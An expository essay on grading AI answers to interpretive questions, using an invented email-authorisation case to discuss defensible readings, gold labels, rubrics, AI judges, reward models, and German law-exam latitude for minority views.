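# Grading AI outputs when the correct answer is an interpretation

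## What makes an answer an interpretation, and how AI answers are graded

Developers grade the answers of AI language models to measure how well a model performs, to compare it with others, and to train it. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that its later answers earn higher grades. Grading is simplest when every question has a known correct answer, as a sum does, or when the answer is a program that must pass a test. Many questions people ask AI systems have neither a known answer nor a test. For example, a lawyer might ask what a clause means, or an auditor might ask what a folder of emails shows. Competent people who have read the same material answer such questions differently and can explain why.

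A *reading* is an interpretation of a body of evidence that answers the question asked. A reading is *defensible* when it fits the evidence and a qualified reader could hold it for stated reasons, even if most qualified readers prefer another.

Consider an invented case. An employee asks a manager about a payment, and the manager writes "go ahead if legal is fine with it". The legal department replies "no objection in principle". The payment goes out. Some months later an auditor gives both messages to an AI system and asks whether the manager authorised the payment. Four readings are on offer:

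- Reading A: yes, because legal's reply met the manager's condition.
- Reading B: no, because "in principle" held something back and the condition remained unmet.
- Reading C: the manager only gave an opinion, and so authorised nothing.
- Reading D: no, because legal refused.

Ten qualified readers, all familiar with how companies approve payments, study the messages. Six favour A, three favour B, one favours C and nobody favours D. These proportions are the *reader shares*. Reading D fails because legal wrote the opposite, but the other three are defensible.

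### Facts, tastes and readings

Experts also disagree about hard questions that have one true answer, so disagreement among them does not by itself make a question interpretive. Suppose the auditor had asked what time legal's reply reached the manager. Two investigators might spend days in the server logs and report different times, but at least one of them would be wrong.

Subject matter is also a poor guide to whether an answer is an interpretation. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 questions about language and literature, each with an ideal answer by the expert who wrote the question. One question quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "excellent wretch" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. The ideal answer rejects the premise because Othello speaks these words before he has any suspicions, and "wretch" was then a term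 of tenderness. On that account, an answer that treats the speech as evidence of existing jealousy gets the order of events in the play wrong, and is mistaken even if it is presented as an interpretation.

Matters of taste lie at the other extreme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from people's preferences, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Lambert contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States. Someone who prefers the second poem hasn't misread anything, and it is hard to see what further evidence could show them to be wrong. A grader can do little more than count how many people prefer each poem.

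The evidence on an interpretive question can eliminate some answers but is not enough to leave only one. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) take an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", where the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen, after a hard winter journey, to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect the heavenly image with her failing health and approaching death. Another might stress the gentle comedy of a practical old woman inspecting heaven as she would inspect a city. Either reader has to account for details such as her acceptance of the city and the fact that the comparison is the narrator's. From such cases, the researchers draw a distinction that matters for grading, between agreeing with a reading and judging it well supported. Two scholars can prefer different readings, respect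 each other's, and still agree that a third conflicts with the text. The researchers present this as familiar scholarly practice and say that its reliability as a basis for grading models still needs empirical testing.

The two readings of Blixen can both be right, since a passage may be sad and funny, but readings A and B of the payment can't both be right. Another item in the LALA benchmark has the same structure as the payment case. A speaker says there is a lot of backstory, and the other replies "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". Foster and colleagues give full credit only to an answer that explains both meanings.

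Whether the manager authorised the payment depends partly on what the message would convey to the people who had to act on it, so the manager's private intention does not settle the question. There is still some force in the objection that this is a hard factual question, because the manager meant something by the message and either A, B or C matches it. But even if intention did settle the question, the auditor has only two messages and no access to the manager's mind, so a grader who marks B as an error is claiming to know more than the evidence shows. Whether a question counts as factual or interpretive therefore depends on the evidence available. If a later email turned up in which the manager wrote "I never approved this, legal hadn't finished", the case for B would be much stronger and the question would be somewhat closer to a factual one.

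### Ambiguity and vagueness

Qualified readers can disagree about short messages for different reasons. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) distinguish two. A task is *ambiguous* when it provides too little information to identify a unique interpretation, and *vague* when it does not indicate where to draw the line. Either can leave an item with more than one correct response, which they call task indeterminacy.

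Their example of ambiguity is a rating task in which raters must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" insults a person or a group. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may connect the word with a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. They disagree because the task leaves out who is speaking to whom, not because either rater was careless.

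*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity using the textbook example of a vague word, "tall": everyone knows what property it refers to, but there is no particular height at which tallness begins. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. The harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, and even after a rater has settled on emotional harm, it may still be unclear whether a given remark is bad enough to count. The paper also sets aside words that have several dictionary meanings but only one that fits the sentence. In a sentence about a river, for example, there is no question about which meaning of "bank" is intended.

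The payment messages are both ambiguous and vague. "No objection in principle" could mean a general clearance or a clearance subject to details that legal had not yet checked. The manager's message could be a conditional instruction or a remark, which makes reading C possible. "Fine with it" is vague because a reader could be quite sure that legal meant "yes, subject to the details" and still wonder whether that is enough approval to count as being fine with the payment.

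The two call for different repairs. Guerdan and colleagues mention adding context to ambiguous items and refining definitions to reduce vagueness. In the payment case, context would be the rest of the email thread, or a record of what this legal department usually means by "in principle". A definition would be a company rule that only an unconditional written clearance counts, which would favour B. Neither repair is always available. The writer of a rating task can reword the instructions, but not messages that two people sent months ago. Evaluators also can't discard every unclear item because, as the same researchers point out, they need to test models on judgements of harm and safety, which many people regard as inherently subjective.

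### How a grade is made

Suppose three models answer the auditor. Answer 1 argues for reading A with full confidence and mentions no other reading. Answer 2 gives A 60 percent, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and explains why someone might hold B or C. Answer 3 gives all four readings equal probability.

The oldest way to grade AI answers is to ask people. A *rater* may judge a single answer for some property, such as accuracy, or compare two answers and say which is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes both set-ups. The usual format is a *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one option even if several seem right. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable.

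Raters differ, so evaluators normally collect several ratings for an item and combine them into a *gold label*, the single rating or answer that counts as correct. A common method is majority vote, which gives A for the ten readers of the payment messages. This label doesn't record that three of them chose B, and it marks B as wrong along with D, even though a third of the field might defend B and nobody would defend D.

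The cost of this shows up in the arithmetic. The ordinary score of a model is the probability that its response equals the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) propose a different target for indeterminate items. Let V be the set of all responses that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. Then:

- ordinary score = P(response = gold label)
- true performance = P(response is in V)

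For the payment question, V contains A, B and C. A model that picks B scores zero on the first measure and one on the second, while a model that picks D scores zero on both. As long as the gold label belongs to V, the first score can never exceed the second, so by definition any error in the first is an underestimate. In the 2024 study's simulation with synthetic data, the underestimate grew as the proportion of indeterminate items rose.

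The second measure is fairer to a model that picks B, but it covers only tasks with a fixed set of options, a limit that the 2024 study acknowledges. It doesn't distinguish Answer 1 from Answer 2, because both give A, which is in V.

Longer answers therefore usually need a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points or levels. The LALA benchmark uses a short one, with which human assessors gave each response a score from 0 to 2 based on how fully it addressed the expert's ideal answer, its accuracy, and its relevance to the question. Six assessors produced 4,012 scores, one for each of 17 models on each of 236 questions. When a literary question had several reasonable interpretations, they judged whether the response covered the points that the question's author considered necessary, so those scores depend a good deal on one person's view.

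Other rubrics consist of many small criteria that an answer either meets or fails. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) states the standard way of turning them into one number. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and a_k is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

An invented rubric for the payment question has three criteria: the answer concludes that the manager authorised the payment (weight 3), it refers to both messages (weight 1), and it doesn't digress (weight 1). Answer 1 meets all three and scores 1. Answer 2 reaches the same conclusion and discusses both messages, but a strict grader may regard its treatment of B and C as digression and give it 4/5, or 0.8. Answer 3 meets only the second criterion and scores 0.2. This ranking results from the rubric rather than the formula,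 because the rubric's author started from the gold label.

This is a realistic way to write a rubric. Lambert reproduces a published prompt that asks a language model to write rubrics for science questions from the question and a reference answer. When a question requires a clear conclusion, the prompt calls for an "essential" criterion stating that conclusion, for example that the final answer is (B). Requiring a specific conclusion is sensible for physics.

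Human graders are slow and expensive, so much of the work now goes to an *AI judge*, a language model that grades model outputs. The judge receives the question, the answer or answers, and instructions much like those a human rater would get. Under one widely copied prompt, also in Lambert's book, the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with a verdict for one answer, the other, or a tie. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. In the LALA project, two AI judges each scored 36,227 responses to reworded versions of the questions, far more than the six human assessors could have graded.

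AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but its errors follow a different pattern. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Averaging over many human raters can cancel out noise, but if an AI judge tends to treat A as the only respectable reading of the payment messages, averaging a thousand of its verdicts won't remove that bias. Evaluators usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with gold labels from human raters, so on contested items the check also misses whatever the gold labels left out.

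### From a grade to a reward

In training, the grade becomes a *reward*, a number that the training process is designed to increase. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution. Elsewhere, the reward may come from human preferences or from a rubric that an AI judge applies criterion by criterion.

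Preferences need an intermediate step, since no human can sit beside the training run and rate every answer it produces. Developers first collect comparisons: a question, two answers, and the rater's choice between them. They then train a *reward model*, usually itself a language model, to give any answer a score r that predicts those choices. The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater choosing answer y over answer z is

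P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50 percent; if the first leads by one point, it is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. If raters mostly choose Answer 1, which is more decisive than Answer 2, it will end up with the higher score, and the reward model will also favor decisive answers to questions no rater has seen.

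For contested questions, it matters that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternative on the screen, not correct in any absolute sense, as Lambert points out. It also matters that the data tend to lose how strongly raters preferred one answer. Some early work had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but reduced the result to a plain choice before training the reward model.

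The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model answers many questions, the reward model or the judge scores the answers, and the algorithm makes small changes to the model's parameters. Each change combines a direction that would make a given answer more likely with a number for how good that answer was. The answer becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic preference-training recipe that Lambert describes, a penalty also keeps the model close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, so that it does not change too much as training raises its scores. After many thousands of rounds, the model produces more of whatever scored well, which on interpretive questions may include answers that commit to one reading.

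Rubrics and AI judges have extended this procedure to open-ended questions that no program can check. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, this makes the procedure depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, which decides whether an answer meets a criterion. For the payment question, a good verifier would have to accept a well-argued case for B, reject any case for D, and detect that Answer 3 treats the two as equals.

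## Deciding which readings are defensible

Before an AI judge can accept a well-argued case for reading B and reject every case for reading D, someone has to decide that B is defensible and D is not. That decision produces a *reference set*, a list of the defensible readings of one question, with reasons, that graders compare answers against. Evaluators need this set before they write a rubric. Otherwise the rubric's author decides which readings are defensible while choosing criteria, as in the payment rubric that gave three of its five points to the conclusion that the manager authorised the payment.

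### Building the reference set

The procedure combines habits from law exams and literary scholarship, and it is not a validated protocol. The evaluator first splits the question. Whether the manager authorised the payment depends partly on facts: whether legal's reply was about this payment, whether it arrived before the money left, and whether this manager had the power to approve such a sum. It also depends on whether "go ahead if legal is fine with it" was an instruction or an opinion, and on whether "no objection in principle" counts as being fine with it. Separating these points shows that reading C differs from A and B over the manager's message, while A and B agree about that message but differ over legal's reply.

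The next step is to check the facts, because a factual error can rule out a reading before anyone argues about it. If the server logs show that legal replied a day after the payment, reading A fails as it stands, since nothing had met the manager's condition when the payment was made. Suppose instead that the reply was about this payment and arrived in time, but the company's records don't show who is allowed to approve what.

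The evaluator then collects candidate readings from qualified readers who work independently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade written law exams, reports that the second person to grade an exam moves towards a grade they have already seen, and readers of emails probably do the same. Each reader writes down the reading they favour, the words that support it, the best evidence against it, and any other reading they would accept from a colleague.

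It is worth asking what else they would accept because favourites alone make a poor list. If a share p of qualified readers favour a reading, the chance that n independent readers all favour something else is

P(reading missed) = (1 − p)^n

About 10 percent of experts choose Reading C, so a panel of ten would miss it about 35 percent of the time. It would take 29 experts to bring that chance below 5 percent, and few evaluators can afford that many per question. Asking ten experts for their second choices as well costs less and should recover many of the rarer readings. Evaluators also have to be able to add readings to the list after grading begins. Nagl recommends that an exam answer go to the examiner if it takes an approach nobody foresaw, and a new reading of the payment messages could go back to the panel in the same way.

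The panel next tests each candidate against the evidence. Four questions cover most cases:

- Does the reading answer the question asked?
- Are its factual claims true?
- Can it account for the words that count against it?
- Does something in the evidence support it, beyond the fact that nothing rules it out?

Finally, the evaluator records each decision with its reasons, including the rejections. For the payment question the record might look like this:

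| Reading | Support | Evidence against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: authorised, condition met | Legal raised no objection and named no open point | "In principle" adds nothing if legal had no reservations | Admit |
| B: not authorised, condition unmet | "In principle" often separates a general view from approval of the details | Legal asked for no changes and no further check | Admit |
| C: only an opinion | The "if" leaves the decision to legal, and no record shows that this manager approves payments | "Go ahead" has the form of an instruction | Admit; reconsider if records show that only this manager could approve the payment |
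| D: not authorised, legal refused | None | Legal wrote "no objection" | Reject |

Reading D has the same verdict as B, that the manager did not authorise the payment, but the panel rejects D's reason for it. The set of defensible readings must therefore list each verdict with its reason. If it listed only "yes" and "no", an answer that invented a refusal by legal would pass.

A reading's popularity does not affect whether it is defensible. Reading C is defensible even though only one reader in ten supports it, and a whole class of students might hear jealousy in Othello's "excellent wretch" and still be wrong.

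### The author, the record and the readers

Panel members can agree on all four questions and still disagree about what the words are evidence of. In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), the literary scholar E. D. Hirsch argues that readers should try to recover what the author meant. He distinguishes this *meaning* from *significance*, which is the meaning in relation to something beyond the text, such as another period or a different system of values. He had already argued in *Objective Interpretation* (1960) that readers must understand a text before they can evaluate it. Meaning, as Hirsch defines it, covers only what a reader could grasp from the words under the norms of the language, so a manager who typed "go ahead" while privately hoping that legal would refuse still meant "go ahead".

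On this view A, B and C are rival guesses, and at most one of them is right. In a line from his 1967 book, which *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* quotes while attacking it, Hirsch describes the root problem of interpretation as having "to guess what the author meant". He accepts that nobody can be certain of having guessed correctly. A reference set would therefore list the guesses that the evidence supports so far, and a candid email from the manager could shrink it to one. Part of the auditor's question is about significance rather than meaning, because even an auditor who knew exactly what both writers meant would still have to decide whether this amounted to authorisation under the company's rules.

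For Hirsch, the author's intention is a standard that readers choose, not one that texts force on them, and he therefore regards it as a matter of ethics. He also maintains that it is the only practical standard for a discipline that aims at knowledge, though not the only possible one.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1982), in *Natural Law Revisited*, puts less weight on what any one writer had in mind. He compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a single book. Each receives the chapters so far and must add one that makes the whole the best novel it can be. Suppose those chapters are the opening of *A Christmas Carol*. The next writer might take Scrooge to be wicked by nature, or to be a good man whom capitalist society has corrupted. If the account of Scrooge's early life rules out natural wickedness, the writer must reject that reading. If both readings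 fit the text, the writer chooses the one that makes the better book. An interpretation must *fit* the material and show it in its *best light*, which for judges means giving past decisions the best political justification.

Dworkin suggests that a judge might set a rough threshold of fit and choose on the merits among the readings that pass it. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since a reading that is far better on the merits may deserve a more lenient test of fit. In the payment case, D falls below any plausible threshold and the other three pass, C by the smallest margin. Careful readers who agree on how well each reading fits the evidence can still disagree about which is best. One who thinks a manager's conditions exist to protect the company will prefer B, and one who thinks employees should be able to rely on a plain reply will prefer A.

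A judge has to choose among the readings that fit because the case needs a decision, but someone writing an answer key doesn't. They can use fit to decide which readings enter the reference set, but if they then keep only the one that shows the material in its best light, they are grading answers by their own values. Dworkin's method is also harder to apply to questions about past events, because he allows an interpreter to set aside parts of the record as "mistakes" if the whole is better for it. Critics have replied that this improves a text instead of interpreting it, and an auditor certainly can't set aside an email because it conflicts with a preferred reading.

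In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, the literary theorist Stanley Fish doubts that there is a stable object for readings to fit. He argues that agreement among readers shows the power of an *interpretive community*, a group with shared ways of reading, and doesn't prove that the object is stable. Fish told Parker in the interview *Stanley Fish* that the idea was a way to avoid the old question of whether meaning lies in the text or in the reader. Clerks who see "no objection in principle" every week may find A too obvious to mention, while compliance lawyers find B just as obvious. Fish thinks his theory has the advantage of explaining such disagreement, whereas someone who believes in fixed meanings has to suppose that one side is refusing to see what is in front of it.

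The three theories treat reading D differently in a variant of the payment case. Suppose the legal department has used "no objection in principle" as a polite refusal for years, but a lawyer who joined last week didn't know this and wrote the reply to mean yes. Reading D now has some support. Hirsch would still reject it, because the lawyer did not mean to refuse. On Fish's account, D may be the only reading that long-serving staff can see. Dworkin would find support for D in the department's earlier replies, but would also consider whether a company should hold outsiders to a private code, which counts against D.

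An evaluator need not settle this dispute for every purpose, since a well-worded question shows which standard applies. "What did the manager mean?" calls for Hirsch's standard. "Would staff have taken this as approval?" concerns how a community would read the message, and "Do our rules, properly understood, count this as approval?" calls for something close to Dworkin's standard. The auditor's wording leaves the standard open, so the evaluator should either reword the question or accept readings under each standard and label each reading with its standard.

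### Answer latitude in German law exams

German courts have had to turn "defensible" into a standard that examiners can apply and candidates can enforce in court. Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, traces it to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court on exams that control entry to a profession. Until then, examiners' judgement of what was right or wrong was final, provided they stayed within what scholars could debate, and no general principle stopped them from marking a defensible view as indefensible. Courts intervened only when the misjudgement was so glaring that the result was plainly untenable. The Constitutional Court found this incompatible with the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to effective judicial protection. A candidate should not suffer professionally because an examiner takes the other side in a scholarly dispute.

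The court gave candidates an *answer latitude* (Antwortspielraum), under which examiners must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. According to Nagl's summary, a defensible but weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points than a stronger one. Rozek likewise notes that a candidate can argue badly for a defensible minority view or apply it incorrectly.

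The Federal Administrative Court explained in 2018 that courts review in full whether a view is defensible, judging it by the current state of the discipline rather than the examiner's own opinion. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), a notice from the office that represents the state of Bavaria in court, reprints the ruling. Rozek adds that courts hear expert witnesses if necessary. Under the ruling, examiners still judge how hard the task was, how persuasive the arguments are, how coherent the answer is, and how much each strength or fault should weigh. On these matters, courts mainly check that the examiner read the whole script correctly, left out irrelevant considerations, applied the same standards to every candidate, and avoided contradictions.

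This restraint is meant to keep grading fair between candidates. Examiners grade each script against the many others they have read. A court that regraded a single script would have to invent its own criteria, which would help or hurt only that candidate.

The 2018 case shows how hard it can be to separate questions for the discipline from questions for the examiner. A candidate had lost marks in the second state exam for leaving out several possible legal grounds for a client's claims, and wanted the courts to review in full whether the answer was incomplete. The court refused. The discipline determines whether examining a given rule is necessary, defensible or far-fetched when solving a legal problem. But whether candidates had to notice the problem at all depends on how the examiner understands the task, and a court checks only that this understanding is intelligible.

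The standard gives fairly clear results for the payment messages. An examiner who prefers A could not mark a careful defence of B as wrong. The examiner could take points off an answer that reached B without explaining what the sender held back by writing "in principle", or that never considered C, if the task could reasonably be taken to require it. The examiner could also mark D as wrong, however well the candidate writes.

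The law relies on a published body of expert opinion, which many interpretive questions lack. According to the Bavarian case record *Umfang und Anforderungen an die Überprüfung von Prüfungsentscheidungen (1. Juristisches Staatexamen)* (Gesetze Bayern, 2020), candidates must support their objections with citations before a court will review a grade. Nobody has published a commentary on what one legal department means by "no objection in principle", so a panel of readers has to take the place of published experts.

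The justification for this latitude also changes, because German law grants it to protect people's careers and a language model has no career. The case for giving a model's answers the same latitude is that marking B wrong would mismeasure the model, or train it to avoid a reading that three in ten experts hold.

### Choosing the readers

When a panel stands in for a discipline, the standard depends partly on who is on the panel. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much labels depend on who supplies them. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, each rated on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of the items, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The crowdworkers and experts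 gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885, and in the other disagreements one pair saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Jha also compared labels from MT-Bench's authors with labels from experts they had recruited. On 246 items where neither group was split, the labels differed in 30.5 percent of cases and the winners were opposite in 8.5 percent.

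Jha regards 9.2 percent as a floor because unanimous items are probably the easier ones, but this is debatable. Including the other items requires a rule for splits within a pair, and the rate of opposite winners across the whole collection ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on the rule. The lowest figure comes from counting every split as a tie, which divides the same roughly 265 reversals by all 10,461 comparisons.

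The design also can't show how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first. Experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the 23.6 percent probably reflects the individuals rather than the group they came from. The raters were also choosing between chatbot answers, not interpreting documents. The study therefore doesn't show that experts and laypeople read contested texts differently at these rates, but it gives good reason to distrust a gold label that comes without a description of the people who produced it.

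The six models finished in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels, because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha warns against relying too much on this result. Changing the pool moved some models' win rates by more than two percentage points, and Jha estimates that shifts of that size have a 28 percent chance of changing at least one model's place in a ranking of six, an 86 percent chance in a ranking of ten, and a near certain chance in a ranking of twenty. Averaging does not help graders who use a reference set, because they apply it one question at a time. Nor does it help anyone who checks an AI judge against human labels item by item. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

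Switching to a new panel of readers should change a reference set less than it changes a gold label. If a second panel split three for A, six for B and one for C, the majority label would change from A to B, but the set would stay the same. This expectation is untested, and it fails whenever the new panel sees something that nobody on the old one could have seen. For example, a panel of Americans might never think of the wartime slur that a Dutch rater connects with "Cheesehead".

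Fish's argument is a reason to draw readers from each group that has to act on the text. For the payment messages, these would be people who send payments, lawyers who clear them and auditors who review them, excluding anyone with a stake in this particular payment. Expertise still matters, because someone who has never seen a company approve a payment may not know whether "in principle" is a reservation or a habit of speech. Evaluators should also record each reader's group with their answer. Jha tried to repeat the analysis on two more datasets but could not, because PRISM had only one rater per conversation and the published version of HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

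### Too wide or too narrow

The panel can reject a reading that nothing supports, even if nothing disproves it, so admitting B and C doesn't mean admitting every reading. Consider a reading E, on which the manager was being sarcastic and "go ahead" was a warning not to. Nothing in the two messages supports or disproves E, so the panel can reject it. An advocate might claim that the manager had a long feud with the legal department, but then the reading depends on a fact that someone can check. Fish (1976), in *Interpreting the Variorum*, instead described a method of criticism as a "superior fiction", with no obligation to be right. If graders adopted that view, a clever advocate could get any reading admitted.

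Panels can also become lenient over time. Nagl reports that exam boards mix scripts with known scores into the pile to catch graders whose severity has drifted. An evaluator could plant D among the candidate readings for the same purpose. If the panel admits D, its other admissions are weak evidence that those readings are defensible.

Strictness can do as much damage. Whoever writes the answer key can leave out B because it seems strained, and every answer that argues for B is then marked wrong. German examiners had roughly this power before 1991. The LALA benchmark's assessors were in a similar position when they credited literary answers for covering the points that one expert considered necessary. A partial remedy is to require evidence for every rejection. For example, "Legal wrote 'no objection'" is evidence against D, but "B is strained" is only a preference. It also helps to have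 someone other than the rubric's author make the final decision, and to let outsiders challenge a rejection with evidence, as German candidates can.

Panel members still decide what counts as evidence and how much fit is enough, so some of their outlook will get into the set under any procedure, as Fish would expect. This shows most in borderline readings. If the panel splits over C, forcing a yes or no would give the threshold of fit the precision that Dworkin warned against. Instead, the panel can record C as unresolved, and the evaluator can send answers that rely on it to a human grader.

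## Writing a rubric that can credit more than one reading

The reference set for the payment question admits readings A, B and C and rejects D. The rubric should then specify how many points an answer for B earns and how many an answer loses for ignoring C. Nagl reviews the choices involved in any grading sheet for long answers, with the evidence for each. Most of that evidence comes from law exams, where examiners have long had to grade answers that reach different results.

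### Criteria written for the task

An evaluator can score every answer on general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, or write criteria for the specific question. General qualities alone have worked poorly in law. Wendlinger and colleagues, whose results Nagl reports, had openly available models grade German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or a rubric, and the grades barely correlated with those of human graders. General criteria work better when the judge also has something specific to compare the answer with. In a benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, the judge used ten general criteria and a reference solution, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Human graders also agree more closely when they have specific guidance. Strecker and colleagues found that grades spread over 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme for the exam, and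 over 2.94 points in a group with one.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed such guidance piece by piece to see which part a judge needs. The study used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, worth 1 to 25 points each. Two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question, producing six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers, then had each of the six configurations grade all eight sheets three times, for 3,456 grades. The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99 percent of full marks on the 16 questions that had them.

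With the full rubric, the choice of judge model hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2 percent. When one model used more reasoning effort to answer, its scores rose by as much as 0.143 of full marks, but when a judge used more reasoning effort to grade, the scores it gave changed by at most 0.006. Six judges that cost more gave much the same scores as the cheap ones.

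Lin then ran two ablations, experiments that remove a component to see what changes, on the twelve questions with the most detailed scoring guidance. The first took away the criteria and their levels but left the official answer. The second took away the official answer too, so that the judges had only the question and the response to go on. The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

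ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_judges + V_rest)

It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, which are not measurably different. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 0.074 of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the differences between writers shrank to about a third.

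Lin concludes that grading depends almost entirely on the official answer. This makes cheap grading possible for a question with one right answer, but for the payment question, the grades depend on which reading is chosen as official. If the key reads "authorised, because legal's reply met the manager's condition", judges who rely on it would mark down a careful argument for B. If they all did so by about the same amount, V_judges would be close to zero and the ICC could be close to 1, because the ICC doesn't measure errors that all the judges share. Nagl has some direct evidence of the problem from the benchmark with the reference solution. The judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution's.

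The experiment is also weakest on the answers that most resemble interpretations. Only three of the twelve ablation questions were essays without an official answer, and the finding about differences between writers rests on five questions where the writers really differed. The six writers' essay scores stayed within 0.04 of one another under all the guidance the judges were given, including a 26-level rubric. No human marked the essays, so there is no way to tell whether they were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

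The official answer may matter less in longer work. According to Nagl, Al Zubaer and colleagues found that when GPT-5 graded German law exams, giving it the grading scheme improved its agreement with human graders more than giving it the sample solution did, and giving it both improved agreement most. With GPT-5.1, though, the same additions lowered agreement, and the comparison covered only 87 scripts.

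An obvious remedy is to give the judge several official answers, one for each defensible reading. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, does something close to this. Each criterion describes a different evidence-supported approach to the same student's difficulty, and a response succeeds if it meets at least one. The benchmark doesn't require several, out of concern that this would favour broad, abstract responses over ones that apply a single approach clearly. An "any one of these" rule would stop graders from failing B, but it would also pass a one-line assertion of B as readily as a careful argument for it.

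### Credit for arguments or for conclusions

Some advice on writing criteria encourages rubric writers to specify conclusions, because conclusions are easy to check. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires contributors to put the specific answer into each criterion. Its guidelines give "Calculates the length of side AB" as a bad criterion and "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" as a good one. Criteria must also rest on official sources, not opinions. On the payment question, little beyond the literal content of the messages could satisfy that rule.

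The guide for *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, recommends criteria that check for explanations. One of its example criteria is whether the response explains why survivors are the primary audience, where a weaker criterion would only check that it identifies them. A response that argues for a different audience still can't meet this criterion. To leave the conclusion open, the criterion would have to check whether the response names a primary audience and supports the choice from the data.

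Nagl recommends giving credit for stating the requirement, applying the facts to it and weighing the argument, but none for a result given without reasoning. Awarding points for such results penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing.

Two invented rubrics for the payment question show how much this choice matters. The first starts from conclusion A, and the second from the reasoning a careful answer would need. Answers 1 to 3 appeared earlier: the confident case for A, the 60–30–10 split with reasons for B and C, and the equal split over all four readings. Answer 4 is new and argues for B. It notes that "go ahead" is an instruction, though a conditional one, and that "in principle" withheld approval of the details. It acknowledges that legal named no open point, but argues that a department with no reservations had no reason to add "in principle".

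The conclusion rubric gives these scores:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the manager authorised the payment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that legal's reply met the manager's condition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both messages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Commits to one conclusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

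The reasoning rubric gives these:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers whether the manager's message was an instruction or an opinion, citing its wording | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Argues from the wording of legal's reply whether it met the condition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives the best evidence against the favoured reading | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
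| Explains why the favoured reading survives that evidence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows from the reasons given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

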